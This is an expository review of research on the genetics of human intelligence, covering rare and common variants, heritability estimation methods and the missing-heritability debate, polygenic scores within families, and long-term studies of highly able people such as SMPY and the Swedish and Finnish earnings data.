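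The *SLC39A8* variant also shows why most people may have nothing to gain from a variant with a real effect. Each copy of the rarer version is associated with a score about 0.8 points lower. But the better version makes up 93.5% of copies, so about 87% of people already have two.

### Rare damaging variants

The variants that do the most harm are rare, partly because natural selection removes them. A protein-truncating variant, for example, cuts short the instructions for making a protein, which usually stops that copy of the gene from working. Van den Berg and colleagues looked at variants found in less than 0.001% of copies of a gene, so each had at most eight carriers in their sample of 438,285 people. Eight people are too few to measure most effects, so researchers pool all the damaging variants in a gene and compare carriers with non-carriers.

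Detecting the effects of rare variants also takes large samples. *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants is not associated with childhood or late-life cognitive ability* (2014) reports a search among 1,596 people that found no association. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function*, used data on 454,787 people and linked rare variants in eight genes to cognitive function. Carriers of a truncating variant in one of them, *KDM5B*, scored 0.55 SD lower on the Biobank reasoning test, or about 8 IQ points. They also had slower reactions and less schooling, and the gene was linked to grip strength, bone density and bipolar disorder.

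Van den Berg and colleagues raised the number of genes to 26, of which 21 reached significance only after they added the imputed scores. Damage to any of the 26 went with lower scores. Fourteen were already on a standard list of genes that cause developmental disorders:

| | Average change in carriers, in IQ points | No average effect available |
|---|---|---|
| On the list (14) | *PPFIA3* −15, *KCNMA1* −8, *GIGYF1* −8, *SPTBN2* −6, *MYCBP2* −5 | *IGF1R*, *CACNA1A*, *TNRC6B*, *KDM5B*, *ATP1A1*, *CACNA1E*, *BCAS3*, *NF1*, *GABRA2* |
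| Not on the list, but found by Chen and colleagues (4) | *SLC8A1* −16, *RC3H2* −12, *ADGRB2* −9, *ANKRD12* −7 | |
| Without strong earlier evidence (8) | *PCLO* −11, *ROBO2* −9, *ANK3* −8, *DPP8* −8 | *TLK1*, *IPO9*, *RB1CC1*, *CHD9* |

Blanks mark genes whose most sensitive test doesn't give an average effect. Several of the other figures are rough. Only 19 people carried a damaging variant in *SLC8A1*, and the 95% range for its 16-point effect is about 10 to 23 points. Genes that pass a strict threshold also tend to do so partly by luck, which inflates their estimated effects. The result for the 26 genes as a group was replicated in two British cohorts of children who had taken real cognitive tests, but no existing cohort is large enough to check each gene separately.

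The effects in all 26 genes range from about 0.25 to 1 SD, or 4 to 15 IQ points. That is dozens of times the effect of a typical common variant, but these variants are so rare that they account for little of the variation in the population. A damaging variant in *ANKRD12* lowers its carrier's IQ by about 7 points, but only about one person in 2,800 carries one. By the variance formula given earlier, damaging *ANKRD12* variants contribute about as much to the differences between people as a single common variant worth 0.2 points.

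Carriers do not necessarily have an intellectual disability. The associations hardly changed when van den Berg and colleagues left out people with a recorded diagnosis, although medical records miss some cases. A carrier whose other variants are favourable might score 8 points lower than they otherwise would and still be above average.

### How the associations change between ages 4 and 16

Rare and common variants also seem to matter at different ages. Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026), in *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, followed 6,495 British children who had taken IQ tests at some or all of the ages 4, 8 and 16. For common variants, they used polygenic scores, which predict a trait from a weighted sum of a person's variants. The traits here were educational attainment in adults and its cognitive component. For rare variants,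 they counted the genes in which each child carried a damaging variant, giving more weight to genes where natural selection removes such variants faster.

Between ages 4 and 16, a child one SD above average on the education score gained about 0.6 IQ points relative to an average child, on top of any advantage at age 4. Over the same years, the disadvantage associated with one SD more gene-disabling variants shrank by about 0.4 points. Both trends remained after the team adjusted for the parents' DNA.

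At age 4, the association with gene-disabling variants was 3.9 times as strong near an IQ of 75 as near 125. By age 16, the difference was no longer clear. The association with common variants grew with age in the middle and at the top of the IQ range, but not detectably at the bottom.

This agrees with the rise in heritability found in twin studies, and suggests that common variants cause it. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores* describes earlier work that also found stronger prediction at older ages, apparently because the same genetic influences grew stronger. It is more surprising that the effects of rare variants fade. Malawsky and colleagues suggest that some of these variants also cause heart, sight or hearing problems that hold a child back until treatment helps, or that the developing brain compensates for a single faulty gene. Either could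 help explain why some parents with no apparent disability pass on a variant that seriously affects their child.

The evidence comes mainly from one group of children, only 1,012 of whom took the test at age 4, so the team had to impute many of the early scores. IQ tests are also less reliable in young children, but if better measurement at later ages were the whole explanation, both associations should have grown.

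### What the genes do

Many of the genes near the common variants are active in the brain. Savage and colleagues found links to the growth and specialisation of nerve cells and to the structure of the synapses that connect them. The cell types that stood out were medium spiny neurons in the striatum, deep in the brain, and pyramidal neurons in the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Lee and Morris point out that this counts against the idea that genes affect IQ mainly through something like physical attractiveness, which might change how teachers treat a child.

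Some variants appear to affect intelligence through brain size. Brain volume correlates with IQ at about 0.25, and the sibling with the larger brain tends to have the higher score. If a larger brain raises intelligence, variants that enlarge the brain should also raise IQ, while variants that raise IQ in other ways need not affect brain size. Geneticists found roughly this pattern. All 24 of the strongest variants for brain volume affected IQ in the same direction, but only 151 of 243 variants for IQ affected brain volume in the same direction. The pattern weakened when larger studies added more variants. Lee and Morris suspect that volume is a stand-in for something else, possibly the number of neurons in certain regions.

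These findings don't show how to build a better brain. Of the 21,368 candidate variants that Savage and colleagues examined, only 146 change a protein. Most of the others lie in or between genes and may affect how much of a protein a cell makes, or when. It is often unclear which gene they act on. Three methods of matching variants to genes produced a list of 859 genes, and all three agreed on only 139.

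Even if we knew the right gene, we would not know what a larger change to it would do. Chabris, Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on genes whose common variants slightly alter the number of platelets in human blood. When researchers switched off the corresponding genes in zebrafish, the fish stopped making platelets. So a gene whose common variants have tiny effects can be essential, and a change that adds 0.3 IQ points may be harmful at ten times the size. Many variants also affect several traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy. Variants associated with higher intelligence tend to be associated with longer life and less schizophrenia, but also with more autism.

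Hsu's argument doesn't require much of this knowledge, because adding up the estimated effects of existing variants takes no understanding of how the variants work. Improving on the best existing variants would require that understanding.

### Does any rare variant raise ability markedly?

Neither Chen and colleagues nor van den Berg and colleagues found a gene in which rare variants raise scores. This is weak evidence that no such variants exist, because both teams selected variants likely to disable or impair a protein. A random change to a working protein is much more likely to harm it than to improve it, and the harmful variants in a gene would hide the effect of a single beneficial one.

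Testing each rare variant separately would not help much either. A variant with eight carriers would have to raise scores by about 24 points on average to pass even the looser threshold that van den Berg and colleagues used for whole genes. Someone in UK Biobank could have a variant that raises their score by 10 points, and these methods would miss it.

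## How much variation DNA explains, and why estimates disagree

Twin studies estimate the heritability of adult intelligence at between 50% and 80%, but the common genetic variants that Savage and colleagues examined account for only about a fifth of the variation in test scores. Geneticists call the difference "missing heritability". It may arise because DNA studies miss relevant variants or use poor tests, or because twin studies count some environmental effects as genetic. To investigate these explanations, geneticists have developed ways to estimate heritability from DNA without comparing identical and fraternal twins.

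### Estimating heritability from unrelated people

Even people with no known family connection differ slightly in how much DNA they share. Barry, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *How to estimate heritability*, describe a method called GREML (genomic relatedness restricted maximum likelihood), which tests whether pairs who happen to share a little more DNA also have slightly more similar scores. It starts by calculating a relatedness figure for every pair of people, i and k:

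Aᵢₖ = (1/M) Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ − 2pⱼ)(xₖⱼ − 2pⱼ) / [2pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

Here xᵢⱼ is the number of copies of variant j that person i carries, pⱼ is the variant's frequency, and M is the number of variants. The relatedness Aᵢₖ is about 0.5 for siblings and close to zero for strangers. If test scores are measured in standard deviations from the average, the product of two people's scores should average h² × Aᵢₖ, where h² is the heritability. With a heritability of 0.4 and a relatedness of 0.01, that average is 0.004. An effect this small can't be detected in a single pair, but it can be detected across the roughly 60 billion pairs that 350,000 people make.

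Unrelated people grew up in different homes, so a shared home cannot explain their similarities, but several other sources of bias remain. As in a GWAS, ancestry may be associated with better schools or higher incomes, a problem called population stratification. Parents' genes can also affect a child through the home, which geneticists call an indirect genetic effect, as opposed to the direct effect of the child's own DNA. If some variants make parents read to their children more, and the reading raises test scores, GREML counts the gain as an effect of the child's own copies of those variants. Assortative mating can also bias the estimate, because it concentrates favourable variants in the same people.

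Older studies using this method measured mainly common variants, so many researchers treated their results as a lower bound on heritability. Barry and colleagues advise caution about this because the method can miss rare variants and also overstate direct effects.

### Adding rare variants

In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (*Nature*, 2026; published online November 2025), Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues applied GREML to the whole genomes of 347,630 unrelated UK Biobank participants of European ancestry. They sorted 40 million variants, some as rare as one copy in 10,000, into eight groups by frequency and by how strongly each variant correlates with its neighbours, so that rare and common variants could have effects of different sizes. Six of the authors work for Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing equipment.

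For comparison, they estimated heritability from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same Biobank, based on how similarity declines from close relatives to distant ones. Both estimates used the same tests, so differences in measurement can't explain a gap between them.

| Trait | From sequences (standard error) | From relatives (standard error) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fluid intelligence" test | 0.328 (0.027) | 0.405 (0.036) | 81% |
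| Education | 0.347 (0.009) | 0.409 (0.015) | 85% |
| Height | 0.709 (0.006) | 0.882 (0.010) | 80% |

Across 34 traits, heritability estimates from DNA sequences averaged 88% of the estimates from relatives. Common variants accounted for 68 of those percentage points and rare variants for 20. For the intelligence test, the remaining gap could be due to chance. So little heritability is missing relative to the estimate from relatives in this sample, but that estimate is well below what most twin studies of adults report.

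In the estimate from relatives, similarity that comes from the home can look genetic, because siblings share more of their surroundings than cousins do. For most traits, Wainschtein and colleagues included a term that could absorb some of this similarity. For the intelligence test, education and height, they used a different model, which allowed for assortative mating but had no separate term for shared surroundings.

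### How ancestry and birthplace changed the estimate

The sequence estimate for intelligence depended heavily on the adjustments. Wainschtein and colleagues adjusted for 240 statistical summaries of ancestry, then grouped people by birthplace into 10, 20, 50 or 100 clusters. The geneticist Sasha Gusev sets out the effect in *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* (Gusev, 2025):

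| Adjustment | Heritability of the intelligence test and education |
|---|---|
| None for ancestry or birthplace | 48–61% |
| Ancestry | 40–43% |
| Ancestry and birthplace, fewer clusters | 38–40% |
| Ancestry and birthplace, 100 clusters | 32–34% |

The same adjustments hardly changed the estimate for height. So a good part of what first looked like genetic influence on test scores had to do with where people came from.

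Nobody knows whether 100 clusters are enough. They average about 3,500 people each, so families with access to very different schools can end up in the same one. The adjustment could also remove too much. If able people move to certain towns and have children there, birthplace will be associated with variants that affect ability, and adjusting for birthplace will remove some of their effect. Gusev accepts that the adjusted estimate could be too high or too low, and concludes that estimates from unrelated people are unsuitable for measuring direct effects on traits like these.

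### Correcting for an unreliable test

The intelligence test in these data is the short Biobank one, with 13 questions and a reliability of about 0.61. Dividing by the reliability corrects the heritability for measurement error:

0.328 / 0.61 = 0.54

The same correction raises the estimate based on relatives from 0.405 to 0.66. The corrected figures are much closer to those from twins, although twin studies use imperfect tests too. If those tests had a reliability of 0.9, correcting for it would raise the twin estimate at age 17 from 0.66 to 0.73.

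The correction assumes that the errors are unrelated to people's genes and that 0.61 is the right reliability for this sample. That figure comes from 52 people who took the test twice, so its 95% range is roughly 0.40 to 0.76. Reliabilities in that range would put the corrected heritability between 0.43 and 0.82. A later check on nearly 30,000 participants who repeated the test over several years gave a reliability of 0.65, and therefore a corrected heritability of 0.51. Some of those people's abilities will have changed between tests, so the reliability on a single day is probably a little higher and the corrected heritability a little lower.

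The estimate of 0.54 is the heritability of whatever the short test measures consistently, which includes skills specific to its verbal and numerical questions as well as g. Correcting for the test's unreliability raises its correlation with g from 0.55 to about 0.70, so g accounts for only about half of the stable differences in scores. The heritability of g itself could be higher or lower than 0.54.

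The correction also doesn't remove confounding. If 0.05 of the original 0.328 reflects ancestry or family background, dividing by 0.61 increases that part to 0.08. The corrected figure of 0.54 is a reasonable estimate if the adjustments for ancestry and birthplace worked, but it is too high if they didn't go far enough.

### Using chance differences between siblings

Siblings share half of their variable DNA on average, but the exact share depends on which pieces each happened to inherit. Markel, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025), in *Nature, nurture, and socioeconomic outcomes*, put the SD of this share at about 4 percentage points. Sibling regression uses these differences. If π is the share of DNA that two siblings have in common, C is the effect of their shared surroundings and h² is the heritability, their scores should correlate at:

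r = C + h²π

A home with more books makes siblings more alike no matter how much DNA they share, so it affects C but not the slope. Ancestry doesn't affect the slope either, because siblings have the same parents. The method also picks up nearly all rare variants, since siblings who inherit the same stretch of DNA inherit the rare variants on it.

The drawback is that siblings vary little in how much DNA they share. If heritability is 0.5, the correlation in intelligence should be only 0.04 higher among pairs who share 54% than among pairs who share 46%. The standard error of the heritability estimate is roughly 1/(0.04√N) for N pairs, or 0.09 for the 80,000 pairs that Markel and colleagues assembled. Reducing it to 0.03 would take about 700,000 pairs.

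Relatedness disequilibrium regression (RDR) extends the idea beyond siblings. It uses parents' DNA to work out how related each pair of people should be, and relies on chance departures from that. It needs DNA from both parents, which few studies have. The table gives results that Gusev and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander report, the latter in *Missing Heritability* (Alexander, 2025):

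| Trait | Sample | Method | Heritability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive performance | Markel and colleagues | Sibling regression | 75% | 20% |
| Education | Markel and colleagues | Sibling regression | 8% | 9% |
| Education | Iceland | Sibling regression | 40% | 15% |
| Education | Iceland | RDR | 17% | 9% |
| Education | Britain | Sibling regression | 14% | not given |
| Education | Mexico City | Sibling regression | −10% | 11% |

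Heritability can't be negative, but an estimate can fall below zero by chance when the true value is low. The results for education suggest a small direct effect that may vary between countries. The one estimate for cognitive performance has a 95% range from about 36% to the maximum of 100%. This range is hard to reconcile with a heritability close to zero, but it is compatible with both 40% and 80%.

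Sibling regression has weaknesses too. It assumes that siblings do not affect each other in ways that depend on their genes, and its estimates can include the effects of interactions between variants, or between variants and the family environment. It is also unclear which way assortative mating biases the estimates. Barry and colleagues warn that it can inflate them, while Alexander thinks it lowers them.

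Geneticists can also run a GWAS within families, by testing whether the sibling who inherited a variant scores higher than the one who did not. When Howe and colleagues (2022) did this in *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, the estimated heritability due to common variants fell from 0.24 to 0.14 for cognitive ability and from 0.13 to 0.04 for education. It fell less for height, from 0.41 to 0.34. Another family-based study, which Gusev discusses in *What are we learning from the genes of siblings?*, estimated the direct heritability of education at 0.072, with a standard error of 0.008. Education is a poor substitute for intelligence in studies of direct genetic effects.

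### Are twin studies wrong?

Gusev thinks twin studies inflate heritability about twofold, because identical twins have more similar environments than fraternal twins do. Averaged over many traits, RDR in Iceland, sibling regression in 23andMe data and sequencing in UK Biobank all give heritabilities of about 30%, while twin studies of similar traits give 50% to 60%. Rare variants probably don't explain the gap, since the sibling method already includes them, and 760 million extremely rare variants added almost nothing to the sequencing estimates on average. Gusev also doubts that interactions matter much for most traits, because sibling regression picks up some interactions that RDR misses, yet the two methods give similar averages.

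Gusev points out that body mass index is an exception. RDR and sequencing put its heritability at 29% to 34%, sibling regression at 39% to 55%, and twin studies at 65% to 75%. Interactions could explain why the sibling estimates are higher than those from RDR and sequencing. If so, the methods may disagree partly because they measure different things, and the explanation may vary by trait.

Others think the same sequencing results vindicate twin studies. Alexander describes their case in *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing Heritability Debate* (2025). Emil Kirkegaard and the pseudonymous writer Cremieux point out that rare variants closed most of the gap with estimates from relatives, as people who trusted twin studies had predicted, and that a better intelligence test would have given a heritability of about 55%. The volunteers in UK Biobank are also healthier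 than average, which could lower the estimate further. On this view, sibling regression and RDR are new methods with noisy results.

Alexander accepts the correction for reliability but does not think it settles the dispute. The estimates from relatives in Wainschtein and colleagues' data are on average about 60% as high as typical twin estimates, even for traits that don't depend on a short IQ test, such as white blood cell count. Critics of twin studies also have trouble explaining the gap for these traits, because few people choose a partner by blood count and it is hard to see how parents could make identical twins' blood counts more similar by treating them more alike. Alexander therefore considers the matter unresolved, though earlier that year he had thought the twin, adoption and family estimates "mostly right".

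That earlier review also gives a reason not to dismiss twin studies quickly. When parents are wrong about whether their twins are identical, the twins' similarity follows their actual type, not what their parents believed. This is hard to explain if parental treatment causes most of the extra resemblance between identical twins, though parents may also respond to how alike the twins already are.

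For intelligence, Gusev's claim of a twofold inflation seems too strong. The averages come mostly from physical and medical traits, and the only sibling regression for cognitive performance gave 75%, with a standard error of 20 points. Gusev cites Markel and colleagues' low result for education but not this one. Still, a single estimate that imprecise doesn't confirm the twin figures, and Howe and colleagues found smaller effects within families, which suggests that studies of unrelated people overstate direct effects. A direct heritability from about 0.3 to 0.7 seems compatible with the evidence.

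### Polygenic scores within families

Polygenic scores can correlate with intelligence for the same misleading reasons as single variants, so geneticists check them in siblings as well as in unrelated people. If the sibling with the higher score also tends to do better on intelligence tests, family background and ancestry can't be the reason, because chance decided which of their parents' variants each sibling inherited.

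Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*, used 6,972 unrelated people and 3,306 pairs of fraternal twins from a British study, although only about 1,000 pairs had test scores at a typical age. Their polygenic score for intelligence came from the data of Savage and colleagues, with participants in the twin study removed. The other large test comes from Herasight, a company that screens embryos. Its researchers built their own score and in 2026 published results for 4,642 sibling pairs in UK Biobank and 736 pairs of American children aged 9 and 10. The figures below are the change in the trait, in SDs, that goes with one SD more of the polygenic score:

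| Sample and trait | Unrelated people | Within families | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| British twins, g in childhood | 0.20 | 0.12 | 60% |
| British twins, g in adolescence | 0.25 | 0.13 | 52% |
| British twins, g in adulthood | 0.30 | 0.15 | 51% |
| British twins, adult height | 0.61 | 0.53 | 87% |
| UK Biobank siblings, short test (Herasight) | 0.41 | 0.36 | 88% |
| American children, g (Herasight) | 0.38 | 0.36 | 96% |

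Herasight's researchers then corrected for the tests' unreliability by dividing the correlation by the square root of the reliability. This raised the Biobank figure from 0.355 (0.36 in the table) to 0.355/√0.607 = 0.46. Combining the two samples gave a direct effect of about 0.45, and a separate statistical model of several tests gave 0.44. If this is right, a sibling whose polygenic score is one SD higher will on average have about 7 more IQ points of underlying ability. Squaring 0.45 also gives a rough minimum of 0.20 for the direct heritability of g, because a score made from imperfectly known variants can't explain more variation than all the direct genetic effects together.

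But Herasight has not disclosed how it calculates the score, and all the researchers work for the company and own shares in it. The journal's three reviewers first asked for the full algorithm. Two later accepted that it would stay secret, and the third strongly recommended rejection. The editors published the study but noted that outsiders can't verify how much of the variation the score predicts. The researchers did repeat their tests with a score built from published data, and they reported similar conclusions about direct effects. Before the study appeared, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer wrote in *Missing Heritability Revisited* that a properly controlled score explains 5% of the variance "on a good day". Herasight's uncorrected result within families is equivalent to about 13%, and Lin and colleagues' result for adults is equivalent to about 2%.

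The ratios in the last column are also puzzling. Lin and colleagues found that about half of the prediction disappeared within families, while Herasight found that nearly all of it remained. Howe and colleagues' figures fall in between, since a drop in heritability from 0.24 to 0.14 corresponds to a ratio of roughly 76%. One possible reason for the disagreement is that the British twins represent the country fairly well, while Biobank volunteers are better off than average and perhaps more alike in family background. Lin and colleagues found that adjusting for parents' education, jobs and income raised the average ratio for cognitive and educational traits from 57% to 78%, which fits this explanation. The American children show no drop even though they come from a broad sample, but there are so few pairs that the 95% range for their ratio is about 70% to 120%.

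Lin and colleagues object to calling the part that disappears within families "bias". They point out that someone who wants to know which children may struggle at school can use any real association, whatever its cause. They add that twin studies may even underestimate heritability, since some genetic differences lie entirely between families and twin studies wrongly attribute their effects to the shared environment. Their point about prediction is fair, but only direct effects count for the argument that someone with more favourable variants would be more intelligent, because giving a person a variant does not give them the home or the ancestry that usually goes with it.

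### How much the exact heritability matters

Hsu's argument that higher intelligence is possible requires that many variants directly affect intelligence and that each person carries only some of the favourable ones. The sibling comparisons support the first requirement, even on Lin and colleagues' lower figures. This step doesn't depend on whether the heritability of g is 0.4 or 0.7.

Heritability (h²) affects how many IQ points a given genetic advantage adds. The standard deviation (SD) of the genetic part of IQ is 15 × √h² points, so quadrupling heritability only doubles it. Someone three genetic SDs above average would gain about 20 points at a heritability of 0.2 and about 40 at 0.8.

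These gains depend on the effects of variants continuing to add up, as they seem to within the range that researchers can observe. Lin and colleagues found no sign that their scores for cognitive and educational traits predicted better or worse at the extremes. Herasight's researchers found no significant interaction between their score and family income, parental education or family conflict among more than 5,000 American children. Neither result covers people with far more favourable variants than anyone now has.

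Heritability describes only how people differ from one another, so it does not bear on the claim that the human range is narrow. The claim that the range is easy to cross depends more on the direct effects of known variants than on total heritability. If half of a polygenic score's predictive power comes from family background and ancestry, choosing variants by that score would raise intelligence only half as much as its performance among unrelated people suggests.

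## Follow-up studies of ability and achievement

Hsu's argument would matter much less if extra ability stopped making a difference somewhere above the average. Someone with far more favourable variants than anyone alive might then get a remarkable test score without achieving anything unusual. Psychologists have investigated whether this happens by testing children and following them for decades, and by testing adults who were already eminent.

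### Terman's children and Roe's scientists

In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman began following about 1,500 Californian children, nearly all with IQs of 135 or more. They grew up healthier, better educated and more successful than average. But their families were also about 1 SD above average in social and economic status, according to *A Century of Findings on Intellectual Precocity* (2023), so it was unclear how much their ability contributed to these outcomes. The Templeton Foundation adds that Terman included few poor and almost no non-white children, and wrote letters of recommendation for many of his subjects, which may have improved the careers he was studying.

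A larger sample makes it easier to separate ability from privilege. When psychologists later picked out the top 1% in ability and the top 1% in family status among 95,650 American tenth-graders, the two groups hardly overlapped.

Two boys who missed Terman's cut, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, went on to win Nobel prizes in physics, while none of the selected children won one. Critics of testing often mention this, and it does show that a single childhood test can miss people of great talent. But the lack of laureates among the selected children is weaker evidence against testing than it sounds. Even if every American science laureate of that generation had come from the top 1% in ability, they would have been only a few dozen people out of roughly 400,000, so a sample of 1,500 would most likely contain none.

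Anne Roe selected people for their achievement and then tested their ability. She studied 64 eminent scientists, all American men, whom other scientists had helped her choose. Converted to IQs, their median scores were about 166 for verbal ability, 154 for mathematical and 137 for spatial. The lowest verbal score was about 121, so a scientist can become eminent without an exceptional score on every ability. The conversion to IQ is rough, and the men had done intellectual work for decades before they took the test. Roe also had no comparison group of less eminent scientists. Her results show that eminent scientists tend to score very highly, but not whether the ablest scientists become the most eminent.

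### The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which began in the early 1970s, avoids several of these problems. It selects children aged 13 or younger by their scores on the SAT, an American college entrance exam for 17- and 18-year-olds. Very able children get nearly everything right on tests meant for their age, so those tests can't measure the differences between them. On the SAT of that period, a 13-year-old needed a score of 500 in mathematics to be in the top 1 in 200, and 700 to be in the top 1 in 10,000.

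The first group (1972 to 1974) came from the top 1% in ability, the second (late 1970s) was somewhat more able, and the third (early 1980s) came from the top 1 in 10,000. In 1992, the researchers added 714 students from leading American doctoral programmes in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) for comparison. *Composing Meaningful Lives* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2023) reports on 334 people from the third group and 525 of the doctoral students at age 50.

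Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014) found in *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* that, of the 1,650 people in the first two groups, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university about four decades after the test and 2.3% were top executives at large or well-known companies. The two groups together had published 85 books and 7,572 refereed articles, obtained 681 patents and won $358 million in grants.

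The top 1 in 10,000 did better still on most measures. Makel and colleagues (2016), in *When Lightning Strikes Twice*, checked whether the results for 320 SMPY participants were a fluke by following 259 equally able children from a separate talent search at Duke University. The table draws on figures that Lubinski and Benbow (2021) give in *Intellectual Precocity*:

| Accomplishment | General population | SMPY, top 1 in 10,000 | Duke, top 1 in 10,000 |
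|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | under 2% | 44% | 37% |
| Doctorate from a top-ten programme | | 22.5% | 16.3% |
| At least one patent | 1% | 15% | 9% |
| At least one peer-reviewed publication | under 1% in STEM | 24% | 39% |
| Tenure at any college or university | | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | | 7.5% | 4.3% |

The Duke figure of 4.3% in the last row is barely higher than the 4.1% for the top 1%. The comparison is unfair to the Duke group, who were only about 40, while the top 1% had about another decade to get tenure. It still suggests that the size of the advantage varies with the sample and the outcome.

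Children qualified as "top 1 in 10,000" with an extreme score in either mathematics or verbal reasoning, so the label doesn't imply that they were equally strong in both. Most had estimated IQs of 160 or more, but some of the best mathematicians had verbal scores near the cut-off for the top 1%. Later, those who were relatively stronger in verbal reasoning tended to write books or work in the humanities, while those stronger in mathematics tended towards science and technology.

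A separate group of 563 children in the top 1% had also taken tests of spatial ability. By age 48, 160 of them had a publication or a patent. Their mathematical and verbal scores at 13 accounted for 10.5% of the variance in which field they published or patented in. Adding the spatial score raised the figure to 18%, much of which a single g score would leave unexplained.

### Does ability stop mattering above a threshold?

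Lubinski and Benbow think earlier studies could not have detected a benefit from ability above an IQ of about 120. They think this is why the research seemed to support the common belief that other qualities matter instead above that point. To detect such a benefit, a study needs a test hard enough to separate the top 1% from one another, a large sample, outcomes that are rare even among able people, and enough time for careers to develop. If the test gives everyone above 135 the same score and the outcome is finishing college, the study will not detect differences at the top.

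To meet these conditions, SMPY researchers divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1% of ability, into quarters by their SAT scores at 13. Over 25 years later, the top quarter were considerably more likely than the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a refereed publication, a patent or an income in the top 5%. Even the bottom quarter did far better than the general population. Lubinski and Benbow estimate that the top 1% contains over a third of the range of ability, though this assumes that every IQ point represents the same difference in ability.

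Park and colleagues (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, grouped 1,586 participants by highest degree: bachelor's, master's or doctorate. In each group, people with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. The pattern also held when the researchers took the quality of the university into account. This suggests that the link between scores and later achievement doesn't exist only because the test gets children into better universities, which then help their careers.

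In 2021 Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris tested the threshold idea in the general population. They used four representative studies that had followed 48,558 people in the United States and Britain, starting as early as 1957, and looked at education, work, health and social life. People with higher ability in youth tended to do better on most outcomes. The relationships were either roughly straight lines or close to zero, and nearly all the curves were too slight to matter in practice. Ability accounted for an average of 0.2% to 25.6% of the variance, depending on the kind of outcome, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.04 to 0.51.

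This is good evidence against a threshold at 100 or 120, because about 4,400 people in a sample of that size should have IQs above 120. It is weak evidence about much higher scores, since only about 65 people should be above 145. Data on those scores come mainly from SMPY and the Duke group, whose ablest members averaged about 4 SD above the mean. The evidence for "more is better" therefore stops at about the level of Roe's scientists.

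People can also see a threshold where none exists if they look only at those who have already succeeded. Suppose a physics department hires people for a combination of ability and persistence. Some of its less able members got in because they are unusually persistent, so ability may seem unimportant within the department even if it helped everyone get hired.

### Top earners in Sweden and Finland

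The most striking recent evidence for something like a threshold comes from incomes. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, matched the conscription tests of 59,000 Swedish men with their later wages. Ability and wages were strongly related overall, but above about €60,000 a year average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income.

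Keuschnigg and colleagues asked how able high earners are, not how much able people earn, so their result doesn't show that high ability fails to raise earnings. The average of +1 SD among the richest is also close to what a linear relationship would predict. If ability and income are linearly related with a correlation of 0.4, the top 1% of earners, who average 2.7 SD above the mean in income, should average 0.4 × 2.7 = +1.1 SD in ability. It is more surprising that average ability is so flat near the top of the income range, because on the same assumption men at the 90th percentile of income should average only about +0.5 SD.

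Occupational prestige also levelled off, but less clearly. The announcement from Linköping University (2023) goes further than the study's abstract and states that differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, professors, judges and similar groups are unrelated to ability. The researchers suggest in the University of Amsterdam (2023) announcement that luck and social background probably play a large part at the top. That announcement also notes that the study covered only Swedish men and only cognitive skills.

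Then the economist Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis in Finland and found no plateau. Finland also tested its conscripts, and the data include 476,000 of the 591,000 native-born men from the relevant years. The two countries look almost the same up to the 90th percentile of earnings. Above that, the Finnish line gets steeper:

| Earnings at age 35–45 | Average percentile on the cognitive test |
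|---|---|
| 80th percentile | about 60 |
| 90th percentile | about 68 |
| Top percentile | about 80 |

Terviö also found that average earnings rose with test scores across the whole range, and more steeply among the top scorers. Earnings rose in much the same way with scores on a personality test, which covered qualities such as self-confidence and leadership motivation.

Terviö calls the difference "a mystery" and the note itself very preliminary. The two countries may draw the line between wages and investment income differently, which matters most for the rich. Future top earners in Sweden may also have taken the test less seriously, perhaps because Swedish men took it before military service and Finns took it during service. Still, the Swedish plateau is a poor basis for a general rule about ability, because it does not appear in neighbouring Finland, which used a similar test.

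Even if income really does plateau, intellectual output need not. Employers rarely pay people in proportion to what they produce. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* describes a gap Shockley noticed in research laboratories in the 1950s, where the best researcher might earn 50% to 100% more than the average while producing ten times as much. Someone who proves an important theorem receives almost none of its value. Able people also choose careers partly by interest, so a country's best mathematicians may be in universities while its highest earners run companies. Finnish patent data are consistent with this, since about 7% of men with the highest score on the visuospatial test became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

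### How small advantages could multiply

Shockley, who shared a Nobel prize for the transistor, offered an explanation for the gap between pay and output in 1957. He had found that most researchers publish little and a few publish a great deal, so that the numbers have a long tail instead of forming a bell curve. He suggested that a researcher has to clear a series of hurdles to publish a paper:

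1. think of a good problem
2. work on it
3. recognise a worthwhile result
4. decide when to stop and write up
5. write adequately
6. profit from criticism
7. submit the paper to a journal
8. persist with the changes that the journal asks for

If pᵢ is the chance of clearing hurdle i, the rate of publication is proportional to p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈. A researcher who is 50% better than average at every step will publish 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6 times as much. The logarithm of the rate depends on the sum of the factors' logarithms, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. Output therefore has a lopsided, lognormal distribution, which is roughly what Shockley found.

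The result depends heavily on how many of the steps a person does better:

| Advantage at each step | Output if it applies to all eight | Output if it applies to four |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 times average | 1.5 times average |
| 25% | 6.0 times average | 2.4 times average |
| 50% | 25.6 times average | 5.1 times average |

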